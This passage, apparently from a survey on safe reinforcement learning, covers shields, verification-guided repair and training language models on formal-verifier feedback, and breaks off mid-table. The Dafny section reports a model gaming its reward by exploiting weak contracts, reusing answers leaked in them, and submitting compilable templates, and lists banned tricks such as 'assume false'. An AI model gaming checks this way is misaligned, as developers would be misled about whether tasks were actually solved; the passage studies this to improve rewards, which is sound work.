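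Their shield tolerates some risk, so it could handle the wet floor. It allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest. With little data, the estimate of a risk is a wide interval, say 10% to 30%. If the limit is 20%, a *robust* shield uses the upper end of the interval and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* one uses the lower end and allows it.

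A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield during exploratory steps, which make up 5% of all steps. As a result, individual actions are no longer covered by the guarantee during training.

In the crossroads task, the unshielded agent learned to take a road with a higher reward, and its final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to zero, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was still unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. In a task with a gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2% to about 4%. A shield computed from the true probabilities was about as safe (4.5%), but the agent's reward was more than twice as high, at 19.86 compared with 8.27.

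Each update can also disrupt learning because it changes which actions are available. In three of the five tasks, reward dropped after the first update and then recovered. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward in two of these three tasks, from 5.27 to −10.74 and from 8.27 to −2.32, but raised it in the third. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit, because the shield mostly had to fall back on the safest available actions.

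*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also enlarges a shield as data arrive, but certifies each larger safe set on data that were not used to propose it.

### Overriding only where verification failed

Most shields check every action, even where the policy is already safe. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how much this slows agents in Particle World, a two-dimensional navigation task. They trained more than 250 agents and chose the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found situations where each could hit a wall. A shield that checked every action changed only 5% to 11% of them, but made the agents 31 to 40 times slower.

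The researchers then divided the possible inputs into regions, used the verifier Marabou to prove the policy safe in as many as possible, and turned the shield on only in the rest. The shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. Merging the unproven regions into larger blocks made them quicker to look up but added some unnecessary checks. In a robot navigation task, three of five policies needed the shield less than 4% of the time, but the guarantee there is only probabilistic because the researchers used sampling instead of Marabou. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses the same division for the safety module of a robot controller.

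ReachECO, a repair method by Kresse and colleagues, builds the overrides into the controller. It stores a correction for each region where it changes the action. A small circuit identifies the region from threshold tests that the controller already performs, and adds the correction to the controller's output. It adds zero everywhere else. In a spacecraft-docking task, the controller with the most unsafe behaviour needed corrections in 3,309 regions, less than 0.001% of the total. The controller for a simulated car needed only 39, which took 42 seconds to find. The car had shown no violation in 1,000 test runs, so some of these corrections may address false alarms.

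### What happens when the shield comes off

A shield leaves the policy itself unverified. In the eight-car platoon, Zhu and colleagues found that the network often proposed another unsafe action right after an override. The shield had to intervene several times before the cars reached a state the network could handle.

Penalising blocked actions doesn't change the reward the agent will earn once the shield is removed. If the agent then keeps learning and exploring on the wet patch, its estimate for hurrying will climb back towards 5, as it did after the offline penalties described earlier.

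*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) finds that suddenly removing the shield leaves agents too reliant on it. It proposes applying the shield with a gradually decreasing probability, so that the agent starts to receive the negative rewards the shield had prevented. This reintroduces violations during training, so the method only suits tasks where violations are tolerable, for example because the shield was stricter than necessary.

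If violations are not tolerable, the simplest option is to keep the shield after training. The proof then covers the network and the shield together, so it holds even if the network alone is unsafe. For example, the proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) depends on a backup controller and a model of the uncertainty, but not on the learned policy. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) recommends a stricter shield for permanent use that blocks whatever the agent has not explored enough. Using this shield during training would have prevented the agent from exploring.

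An agent that will always have a shield should also train with it. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that trained under the shield learned to do well within its limits. A shield added only after training could clash with the strategy the agent had learned and hurt its performance more.

Another option is to prove that the policy no longer needs the shield. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives a condition for safe actions that can either trigger overrides at run time or serve as the specification for a neural-network verifier. If the verifier proves that every action of the network satisfies the condition, the shield would never act, so the developer can remove it. With REVEL, the developer can instead deploy the latest symbolic policy on its own, since it is already proven safe, but may lose some of the network's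 performance.

Changing the policy can also take less time than repeatedly overriding it. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares the two on systems that encounter new obstacles, with 200 runs for each arrangement. In one arrangement, local repair took 95.7 seconds in total and succeeded in every run, while shielding took 573.2 seconds and succeeded in 97%. The repair dealt with each new obstacle once, but the shield had to step in whenever the system met it again, so the difference in time would be smaller over fewer runs.

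## Training language models on verifier feedback

The policies described so far chose a steering force or a move on a grid, and a verifier could examine that choice across a whole model. When the policy is a language model, its action is text, such as a plan, a program or an access rule. The correction loop still works, but the verifier checks the text rather than the policy that produced it.

### Ranking driving plans with a model checker

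Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, built an early loop of this kind. They asked Llama2-7B, a small open language model, for the steps of driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. They then prompted it to rewrite the steps using a fixed list of observations ("car from left") and actions ("turn right"). An algorithm turned the rewritten steps into an automaton with one state per step. They combined this automaton with a hand-built model of the junction and used the model checker NuSMV to test the combination against 15 traffic rules written in temporal logic.

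One plan had the car look left for traffic, then check for pedestrians on the right, then turn. NuSMV found that another vehicle could arrive from the left during the pedestrian check, and the car would turn without looking again. After training, the model wrote a plan that checked for both at once and satisfied every rule.

Training used only the number of rules that each plan satisfied, not the counterexample. For any two plans for the same task, the researchers preferred the one that satisfied more rules. They used about 3,000 such pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to 90%.

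Counting satisfied rules is a crude way to score a plan. A car that stopped and never moved would satisfy all five of the rules the paper gives as examples. The check also assumes that every action succeeds and that the rewritten steps mean the same as the original ones. However, the plans also followed each of those five rules more often in a driving simulator after training, so the improvement wasn't confined to the hand-built model.

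### A pass as the reward

Yang and colleagues collected their pairs before training began. Later systems check new text throughout training and turn each result into a reward. Most of them use *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each task, the model writes a group of K answers and the verifier scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

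Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If two of eight answers pass, for example, the mean reward is 0.25, each pass gets an advantage of 1.73, and each failure gets −0.58.

If all eight answers fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the probability that a group is useful as 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ, where K is the number of answers in the group and p is the chance that a single answer passes. With K = 8, nearly every group is useful when p = 0.5, but only about 15% are when p = 0.02.

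In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to TLA+, a language for specifying distributed systems. The model writes the specification, including the property that the system should satisfy, and the model checker TLC tests it. They first trained a 20-billion-parameter model on verified examples, then used GRPO to train it to repair its own rejected specifications, with TLC's result as the reward.

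The trained model solved 9 of 30 held-out problems (30%) with one attempt at each. In the group's earlier study of 25 models, the best untuned public model passed 8.6%, but that result evidently doesn't come from single attempts at the same test, because 8.6% of 30 isn't a whole number. A version trained with DPO from the same starting point solved 6 problems (20%). *TLA-Prover* concludes that fresh feedback from TLC is a stronger signal than fixed preference pairs, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence for this.

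Tan's experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task has an English description and a contract. The contract's "requires" clauses state what the program may assume about its input, and its "ensures" clauses state what must be true of its output. Programs rarely verified at first, so Tan used a *staged reward* of 1 for a program that verifies, 0.1 for one that compiles but fails verification, and 0 otherwise. Over about 200,000 verifier calls, a 7-billion-parameter model's mean reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

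This mean counts each program that compiled but failed verification as 0.1, so it is not the share of verified programs, although the thesis sometimes treats it as one. A mean of 0.581 would correspond to 53.4% verified if all the failed programs compiled (0.534 + 0.1 × 0.466 = 0.581), and to 58.1% if none did. The starting value of 0.022 could have come entirely from programs that compiled but failed verification.

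### Passing without solving the task

Tan then read some of the programs that had produced the rising reward. The training run had saved outputs for only five held-out tasks, but they showed three ways to get reward without doing the intended work.

The first was to exploit a weak contract. A task about packing cowbells required only that the result not be negative, so this program verified:

```
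method solve(...) returns (result: int)
    ensures result >= 0
{
    result := 0;
}
```

The second was to use an answer already in the contract. One task was to compute the farm area left after some land was taken out of use. Its contract defined a helper function that computed this area, and the model called that function. The third was to write a template that compiled, which earned 0.1 without any progress towards a proof. During training, the programs for the five tasks became short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next.

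The verifier's output was correct in all of these cases. Tan distinguishes the *given* specification (the contract in the file) from the *intended* one (what the task's author wanted). A Dafny proof covers only the given specification, and reinforcement learning finds the gaps between the two because they are often the easiest source of reward. The agent that satisfied the wet-floor specification by never leaving the start exploited the same kind of gap.

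Tan had blocked the more obvious tricks before this run. A program received no reward if it changed the contract, for example by replacing "ensures sorted(a)" with "ensures true". The same applied if it contained "assume false", from which Dafny can prove anything, or an annotation that switches verification off. The thesis defines "strict success" as a pass that uses none of these tricks. But the cowbell program leaves the contract alone and uses no forbidden construct, so it counts as a strict success.

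Comparing contracts can't fix a contract that was weak from the start, so Tan filtered the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution the contract leaked. Of these, 1,149 passed. The first run had drawn its tasks from APPS, where 196 of 677 passed. This low rate suggests that exploitable tasks were common, although some of the removed tasks may simply have been too easy. Five saved tasks aren't enough to determine how much of the 0.581 came from gaming.

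Training on the cleaned tasks was much harder. The mean held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. Tan's explanation is that the filter made the reward more accurate but also rarer, so more groups contained only failures. Choosing the data is therefore part of designing the reward, and removing every easy pass may leave the model with nothing to learn from.

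A model that writes its own specification can get an undeserved pass even more easily, by writing a property that is always true. Spencer and colleagues test for this by making a small automatic change to the property and running TLC again. If the property is "at most one process holds the lock", changing "one" to "zero" makes TLC report a violation as soon as a process takes the lock, so the original property ruled something out. But if the property is "n is at least 0 or less than 5", changing 5 to 4 has no effect, because both versions are true of every number. A specification earns the top grade, Diamond, only if TLC passes the original and rejects the altered version.

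At every checkpoint, the share of specifications that earned Diamond equalled the share that passed TLC, so none of the passes relied on an empty property. The test doesn't check whether a property is the right one. For a lock shared by three processes, the property "at most three processes are waiting" can pass TLC and fail when three is changed to two, but it doesn't rule out two processes holding the lock at once. *TLA-Prover* acknowledges this gap and reports that most of its Diamond specifications reuse a narrow template.

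### Returning the evidence for another attempt

A pass-or-fail reward discards most of what the verifier found. Dafny reports which clause it could not prove, and a model can use that report to revise its program. Tan therefore trained a 30-billion-parameter model in episodes of up to four attempts. After each failed attempt, the model received the original task, its latest program and Dafny's error messages.

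The reward for success was 1 on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, 0.56 on the third and 0.42 on the fourth, to encourage early success. Changing the contract or bypassing the verifier now brought a penalty of 0.5 instead of a reward of zero. Code that compiled but failed verification still received 0.1.

By the end of training, the 30-billion-parameter model verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks within four attempts, up from 5.4% before training. The 5.4% is a better baseline than the one the thesis uses, which is the 9.7% from the earlier run on the cleaned tasks, because that run used a smaller model, a single attempt and a different score.

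The model mainly learned to write better first attempts, and hardly any of the improvement came from repairing failed ones. Of 320 saved held-out episodes, 90 ended with a verified program, 87 of them on the first attempt. Only 3 of the other 233 recovered from a failed first attempt. In more than half of the training episodes that began with a failed attempt, the model's later edits shrank to almost nothing. The error messages may still have helped during training.

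In one of the rare repairs, the model fixed a program that finds the largest element of an array. The program's loop invariant, a statement that must hold at the start of every pass through the loop, was too weak to prove the result. On its fourth attempt, the model split the goal into two facts: the current maximum occurs in the part of the array already examined, and nothing in that part exceeds it. Dafny's message had identified the clause that failed, but the model had to work out these two facts itself, a step that was missing in other cases.

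### Showing the model an offending request

Some verifiers can return a concrete case. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) train language models to write access rules in Cedar, a language for specifying who may do what in a computer system. (Cedar's users call a set of these rules a "policy", but here the policy being trained is the language model.) Cedar is deliberately limited in what it can express, so a solver can determine exactly which requests a set of rules allows.

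In one example, a company lets its finance managers issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the company network. A natural mistake is to write the network exception as a separate rule and forget to repeat the business-hours condition. The verifier then returns a counterexample: a request by a finance manager on the company network to issue a payment outside business hours.

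Each task comes with three kinds of check:

- A *ceiling* check fails if the rules allow a request that they should deny.
- A *floor* check fails if they deny a request that they should allow.
- A *liveness* check fails if they allow none of the requests that a workflow needs.

Rules that deny everything pass every ceiling check, so the other two kinds are necessary to stop the model from collecting reward that way.

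Zhou and colleagues first trained on verified examples. This raised the share of correct answers from a 9-billion-parameter model from 2.7% to 42.9%. The share written in valid Cedar rose from 45% to 99%, but only 6% of the valid answers had been correct before, compared with 43% afterwards, so the model learned more than the syntax. They then tried six ways of using the verifier in reinforcement learning. The most successful, RAISE-OC, gives guidance only on tasks the model can't yet solve:

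1. Sample eight answers to a task. If some pass and some fail, apply ordinary GRPO. If all pass, skip the task.
2. If all eight fail, find the checks that failed most often, up to four of them.
3. Sample eight new answers. Each prompt includes a description of one failed check and, if the solver found one, an offending request.
4. Score the new answers against all the checks, so that fixing one error by introducing another earns nothing.
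5. Update the model as if it had written these answers without the guidance.

The model won't have the guidance when people use it, so the update counts a guided success only to the extent that the model could have produced it alone. It does this by weighting each token (a word or part of a word) by its probability without the guidance, divided by its probability with it. If the guidance raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the token's starting weight would be 0.25.

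The table gives the share of 375 held-out tasks that each version solved in one attempt, without feedback.

| Feedback during reinforcement learning | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (verified examples only) | 42.9% | 46.4% |
| Pass or fail | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| Share of checks passed | 42.1% | 46.9% |
| Which checks passed | 43.7% | 43.5% |
| Descriptions of failures, used to revise answers | 42.7% | 46.1% |
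| Descriptions of failures, given to a copy that acts as teacher | 43.7% | 45.6% |
| Descriptions and offending requests (RAISE-OC) | 46.9% | 48.0% |

Partial credit helped little here, even though Zhou and colleagues capped the reward for answers that looked far too permissive or far too strict. The 27-billion-parameter model rewarded for the share of checks passed did slightly better than RAISE-OC on individual checks but solved fewer whole tasks, which matters because a single failed check on an access rule can let the wrong person in.

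RAISE-OC's advantage is small and should be treated with caution. It solved 15 more tasks than the starting model at the smaller size and 6 more at the larger one, but each version was trained only once. When training used at most two failed checks instead of four, the 9B model scored 41.9%, below where it started, yet it scored 44.5% when training used only one. This erratic pattern suggests that results vary by several points from run to run. On a separate set of 221 tasks, the smaller model solved only two more with RAISE-OC than with training on pass or fail.

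The 9B model also outperformed GPT-6 Astra (33.6%) and Claude Opus 5 (30.7%), which had not been trained on Cedar for this task. Zhou and colleagues point out that the same software generated the checks for training and testing, so their models may partly have learned how that software interprets ambiguous requirements.

The offending requests were far more useful when the model could see them while answering. The 9B model that had trained only on examples went from 42.9% to 64.0% when it could revise a wrong answer once after seeing the failed checks and requests. When told only that the answer was wrong, it reached 45.3%. Tan's model, by contrast, almost never recovered from a failure. A concrete request may be easier to act on than a clause that Dafny couldn't prove, and a missing condition is probably easier to add than a missing loop invariant. The models and tasks also differ, so the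 two studies don't show which explanation matters most.

### Counterexamples that the model writes itself

Many verifiers can't supply a concrete counterexample. Verus, a verifier for Rust, often reports only that an invariant or a final condition failed. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, train a 32-billion-parameter model to write the missing counterexample. The model receives a failed proof and the error message, then describes a program state, traces what happens from that state, explains the violation and writes a repaired proof.

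In one task, a program scans a list of prices and tracks the largest profit from buying once and selling later. Its loop invariant required the profit found so far to be at least as large as any profit in the whole list. Verus reported only that the invariant failed before the loop. The model's counterexample used the prices 5, 3 and 7. Before the loop starts, the recorded profit is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 would earn 2. The counterexample makes it clear that the invariant should cover only the prices already scanned.

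No solver checks these counterexamples. A counterexample earns reward only if the repaired proof passes, so training favours those that help repair the proof. A false one can waste an attempt, but Verus still checks the result, so it can't make a bad proof pass. A separate program compares the old and new code, and the reward is zero if the model changed anything except the proof.

A failed proof often lacks several invariants, and some of them depend on others. In a binary search, for example, a claim about the values to the left of an index is of little use until the proof has established that the index lies within the array. Sun and colleagues found these dependencies in advance by running Verus on different subsets of the invariants in a correct proof. During training, they added a reward equal to

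(share of the expected invariants present) × (share of dependencies in the right order)

If a repair contains four of five expected invariants and puts three of four dependencies in the right order, this term is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The model can receive it even if Verus rejects the proof, so it is another form of staged reward. The table shows the results on 471 problems, with up to ten attempts at each.

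| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Examples with ordinary reasoning | 39.3% |
| Examples with counterexamples | 50.5% |
| The same, then pass-or-fail reward | 53.7% |
| The same, then reward for dependencies as well | 61.6% |

Partial credit worked much better here than in the Dafny and Cedar experiments. A likely reason is that it rewarded the facts a correct proof needs, while a Dafny template could earn credit just for compiling. Unlike Tan's reward, the dependency reward also requires a correct proof of every training problem. More than half of the test problems came from one set of programs with obscured variable names, where the gain was large. With the seven test sets weighted equally, the dependency reward raises the result only from 51.0% to 54.0%.

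Sun and colleagues also tested whether the counterexamples helped other models repair proofs. They gave three models 118 failed proofs, along with either the trained model's counterexamples or ordinary written reasoning about the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 39.0% with the counterexamples and 31.4% with the reasoning, DeepSeek-V4 repaired 19.5% and 11.9%, and Qwen3-Coder repaired 15.3% and 13.6%. The counterexamples therefore carried some information about the errors, even though nobody had proved them valid.

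### Which step deserves the blame

An agent that shops online or tidies a simulated house may take dozens of actions before it gets a score. GRPO gives all those actions the same advantage. Suppose an agent finds the right shoes, checks the colour and price, and then buys the wrong size. The attempt fails, so training discourages the careful search along with the mistake.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, look for the missing information inside the program that computes the score. This program checks one finished attempt and doesn't prove anything about other attempts, so it is closer to a test than to a model checker. But it usually combines several separate facts, such as the product, the size and the price. VICT uses them as follows:

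1. Split the final check into its separate facts, and confirm that together they reproduce the original score.
2. Find the actions that changed, revealed or finalised each fact.
3. Find a small set of facts that would change the score if they had been different.
4. Adjust the advantage of the actions linked to those facts, up to a fixed limit.

In the shoe example, VICT can correct the choice of size without changing the search. If the records don't clearly link a fact to an action, VICT makes no correction for that fact.

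Training a 7-billion-parameter model with VICT instead of plain GRPO raised its success rate from 77.6% to 93.7% on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and from 66.1% to 83.6% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best of the other methods for assigning credit reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 76.2% on WebShop.

Li and colleagues also ran a control in which they linked facts to actions at random. Success fell to 79.4% and 67.3%, barely above plain GRPO, so the gain depended on linking facts to the right actions. Simply rewarding each fact that came out true helped, giving 88.6% and 78.2%, but this reward didn't identify which action was responsible.

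A link shows that an action affected something the score depends on, but it does not prove that the action caused the success or failure. Several actions may also share credit for the same fact. Someone has to write the code that exposes the facts, which took 6.5 to 11.5 hours in these experiments. The method cannot be used with a verifier that returns only a verdict, because it needs separate facts to trace.

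### A verified output is not a verified policy

When NuSMV verifies a driving plan written by a language model, the proof covers every run of that plan at the modelled junction. The plan is a policy in the earlier sense, since it chooses an action for each situation. But the proof doesn't cover the language model, which may write a faulty plan the next time someone asks.

Verifying the language model as a policy would require proving that every text it might write, for every permitted request, meets the specification for that request. None of these systems attempts this. Exact verification is already hard for control networks with a few hundred neurons, and these models have billions of parameters. Their success rates are measured on test cases. For example, after further training on the access rules of a single simulated organisation, RAISE's 9B model solved 243 of 256 new cases and got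 about one in twenty wrong.

A developer can check each output and release only those that pass, which gives a guarantee without verifying the model itself. The verifier then acts like a shield, and the guarantee covers the model and the verifier together. It holds however badly the model was trained, because training affects only how often an answer passes. RAISE-OC is meant to work without a verifier once training ends, but 53% of the 9B model's answers on the main test failed at least one check. Its access rules have no such guarantee if they are used unchecked.

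Further training can invalidate a proof about a control policy. In contrast, a verified program or access rule stays verified even if the model that wrote it changes, as long as its text and specification stay the same, though each new output from the model needs its own check.

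## Whether the loop ends and what a passed check proves

When a correction loop runs out of rounds, time or memory, the developer can't tell whether a few more rounds would have been enough. Researchers have proved that some loops always succeed after finitely many rounds, but others can run forever even when a safe policy exists.

### Repair with infinitely many constraints

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write repair as an optimisation problem:

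```
minimise over θ:   J(θ)
subject to         f(θ, x) ≥ 0    for every permitted input x
```

Here θ stands for the network's weights and J(θ) measures how badly the network does its task. The function f(θ, x) is negative if the network violates the specification at input x. There are infinitely many inputs and therefore infinitely many constraints, so the loop starts with none and adds them one at a time:

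1. Find the weights with the lowest J that satisfy the constraints so far.
2. Have the verifier find the input with the lowest f for those weights.
3. If that f is at least 0, stop. Otherwise, add a constraint for that input and return to step 1.

If this loop ends, its result is optimal as well as safe. The final weights have the lowest J under some of the constraints and also satisfy all the others, so no weights that satisfy every constraint can do better. (If step 1 finds only a local minimum, as training usually does, the result is only locally optimal.)

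Whether the loop ends depends on where the worst inputs can lie. Suppose f is linear in x, as it is for a linear regression model with a linear specification, and the permitted inputs form a box. A linear function on a box takes its lowest value at a corner, and a box has finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return a corner that is already among the constraints. The current weights satisfy that constraint, so the lowest value of f is at least 0 and the loop stops.

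The same argument works for a single neuron. Its output isn't linear, but increasing one input variable while the others stay fixed can move the output in only one direction. From any worst input, we can therefore move each variable in turn to one end of its range without raising f, and reach a corner that is also a worst input.

With so few possible counterexamples, a linear model doesn't need the loop. When Boetius and colleagues repaired small regression models used to look up database records, they included the constraints for every corner from the start. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met the specification afterwards, compared with 58% and 30% for two older tools that use counterexamples. The other 28% could not be repaired, because their method finds a repair whenever one exists.

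### Inputs without limits

With unbounded inputs, the loop can run away from the answer. In one of their examples there is a single parameter θ, x can be any real number, and

J(θ) = max(−θ, 0)

f(θ, x) = max(θ − x, 0) + max(−θ, 0) − 1

The best solution that satisfies every constraint is θ = −1. But J is lowest when θ is 0 or more, so the loop may start at θ = 0. The verifier can then return x = 0, where f is −1. The loop raises θ to 1, which removes this counterexample without increasing J. Now x = 1 is a counterexample, so the loop raises θ to 2, and this continues forever. If x could be at most 10, the same loop would stop at θ = 11.

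The most important case for control policies is a neural network with bounded inputs, since sensor readings normally have limits. Boetius and colleagues could not determine whether the loop ends in this case, and the question still seems to be open. The bounds keep counterexamples from growing without limit, but the worst one may lie anywhere within them and can move whenever the weights change, so there is no finite list of counterexamples to exhaust. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* claims only that the policy is safe *if* a loop with a verifier ends.

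Deciding whether a repair exists may also be very hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows why the usual verification methods don't carry over to this problem. When the weights are fixed, each neuron contributes only linear conditions on the inputs. In a repair the weights are unknown too, and multiplying them by the unknown values that pass through the network makes the conditions polynomial. This result doesn't address how many rounds the loop takes.

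### When any counterexample will do

The proofs for linear models and single neurons assume that the verifier returns the worst violation. Most verifiers stop at the first one they find, and Boetius and colleagues show that this can prevent the loop from ending.

In the example, θ must be at least as large as every x between 0 and 1, and J is the size of θ. The answer is θ = 1. Each round, the loop raises θ just enough to remove the counterexample it was given.

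| Round | θ before the round | Counterexample returned | Worst counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 1 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 1 |

The counterexample in round N is 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). Each counterexample is real and each correction improves θ, but θ never exceeds 1/2. The worst counterexample, x = 1, would have corrected θ in one step.

A margin prevents this. If the correction must make θ at least 0.01 larger than each counterexample, every round raises θ by more than 0.01, and the loop ends within 100 rounds whatever the verifier returns. The same idea extends to neural networks if the weights are bounded and f changes at a limited rate as the weights change. Each new set of weights must then be at least a fixed distance from every earlier set, and a bounded region can contain only finitely many such points. The loop therefore ends with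 either a proof or constraints that no weights can satisfy.

The number of points that fit grows exponentially with the number of weights, so for a real network this bound is far too large to be useful. The argument also fails for policies with discrete actions, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the action and change the rest of the run.

In practice, Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of endless loops when they repaired image classifiers and aircraft-control networks with a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample. They don't know why such loops end so reliably.

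### Good mistakes and finite choices

The theory of CEGIS seems at first to contradict the example above. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) ask whether a learner can solve more problems if the verifier chooses its counterexamples well. Their example is a program that must accept only the integer grid points in the square with opposite corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and all of them. The learner starts with a program that accepts every point. A verifier that always returns the wrongly accepted point nearest the centre might return (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which determine all four sides.

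Yet they prove that minimal counterexamples do not enlarge the set of problems that a CEGIS learner can solve. On a grid, only finitely many points are closer to the centre than a given counterexample, so the learner can ask about each of them and find the minimal one itself. Between 0 and 1, infinitely many numbers lie on either side of any counterexample, so the learner can't find the minimal one by asking about each of them.

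Which problems the loop can solve also depends on the learner's memory. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) studies a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than some correct example the learner has already seen. For a learner with unlimited memory, this restriction makes some problems unsolvable and no new ones solvable. For a learner with limited memory, it can also make new ones solvable, because the learner can work out which correct examples it has seen and forgotten from the counterexamples the verifier withholds.

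The loop must end if there are finitely many candidate policies and each counterexample permanently rules out at least one. The agent on the wet floor has two policies to choose from, so it needs at most two checks. But a 20 × 20 grid with four moves per cell has 4⁴⁰⁰ policies, or more than 10²⁴⁰, so the guarantee is useful in practice only if each counterexample rules out a great many policies at once.

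Jha and Seshia also show that when only one program is correct, the learner needs at least as many examples as a helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest program in the class. This number is called the *teaching dimension*. Finding the correct program with the fewest queries is NP-hard.

### Cycling and forgetting

All of these results assume that a removed counterexample stays removed. In the repair problem it does, because each counterexample becomes a permanent constraint. Reinforcement learning usually turns counterexamples into practice episodes or a penalty, and later training can undo the correction. A policy may learn to handle situation A, fail at B as a result, then learn to handle B and forget A. Ji and Filieri's convergence result avoids one such cycle by assuming that some maximal-reward policy is safe, which is false in the wet-floor example.

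Storing every old counterexample helps only if the correction step satisfies them all at once. König and colleagues' CartPole loop instead rejects any policy that is verified for fewer steps than the last one. The number of verified steps therefore never falls, and with a goal of 200 steps, it can rise at most 200 times. But the loop can still produce any number of policies that are rejected or only match the last one, and none of their runs reached the goal.

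Such a rule can also block useful changes. In Lu and colleagues' mountain-car repairs, protecting the regions already verified left fewer verified regions in total.

False alarms can also keep a loop from ending, because there is no real failure to correct. Marzari and colleagues describe policies with an internal memory as a difficult case. The verifier should consider only the memory states that some real sequence of observations could produce, but nobody has an efficient way to identify them. The usual approximations include impossible states, so the loop may keep training the policy to handle situations that cannot arise.

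### When the model is wrong

A proof covers one policy in one model, against one specification and often for only a limited number of steps. The CartPole tree with 12 failing starts, for example, had passed a 10-step check.

The model is usually the weakest part of the guarantee. Marzari and colleagues point out that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems face disturbances and conditions that change over time. On the wet floor, walking slowly has an unsafe probability of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 in the model, which is under the limit of 0.15. If the real chance of slipping directly from the start is 0.14 instead of 0.1, the total is 0.16 and the policy exceeds the limit, even though the proof is correct for the model.

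Abate describes two ways to allow for a known limit on the error. The first is to tighten the specification. If the model's answer can be off by at most 0.02, the developer proves a limit of 0.13, which the policy meets. The second is to put the uncertainty into the model by giving each transition a range of probabilities, then check the worst case. If all three probabilities in the example could be 0.02 higher, the total is at most

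0.12 + 0.22 × 0.12 = 0.146

and the proof survives. If they could be 0.03 higher, the total could reach 0.16, and it doesn't.

These ranges can be estimated from data. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,000 observations each at the start and on the patch are enough to estimate all three probabilities to within 0.02, with 95% confidence. Ranges half as wide require four times as many observations. The guarantee is then statistical, and it assumes that the floor doesn't change after the measurements.

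Robustness to unknown probabilities can cost a lot of reward, as it did in Brorholt and colleagues' gravity-well task.

A runtime check can catch some of the remaining errors. It compares the outcome of each step with those the model allows and switches to a backup controller if there is no match. This works for a gust stronger than any in the model, if the backup can still recover. It doesn't work for a slightly wrong slip probability, because a single slip is possible whether the probability is 0.10 or 0.14, and telling the two apart takes hundreds of runs. A shield computed from the same wrong model misses the same errors as the proof.

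### Safe because nothing happens

The wet-floor agent satisfies its specification if it never leaves the start. An office robot that must stay out of the conference room when the room is busy can likewise satisfy its specification by never leaving its charger. A rule of the form "if A, then B" also holds if A never happens, so "every request gets an answer" is true of a system that blocks all requests. Language models that write programs found and exploited such gaps when they were rewarded for passing a check.

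The usual remedy is to add a second requirement that an idle policy can't meet. On the wet floor, the designer could require the agent to reach the goal with probability at least 0.85. An agent that walks slowly reaches it with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.88, while one that stays put never reaches it. For an "if A, then B" rule, the model checker can separately confirm that A is reachable.

The second requirement may need a deadline. Mandal and colleagues' docking proof, for example, would permit a journey of many millions of steps. Adding "within 100 steps" to the specification rules this out but makes it harder to prove. Even with these additions, a specification may omit something that matters, so developers still need to check the return and watch some runs.

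### After the next update

A proof about a neural policy applies to one exact set of weights, so it no longer applies after a single further training step. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured how much less safe further training can make an agent. They trained ten agents to cross a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake safely, trained them further on a map with the holes in different places, and tested them on the first map again.

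One group used ordinary training. Another used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task. The third used the researchers' own method, SafeAdapt. All three learned the new map perfectly, and the table shows how they did on the old one.

| Further training | Safe choices where a hole is within reach | Safe runs | Runs that reach the goal |
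|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
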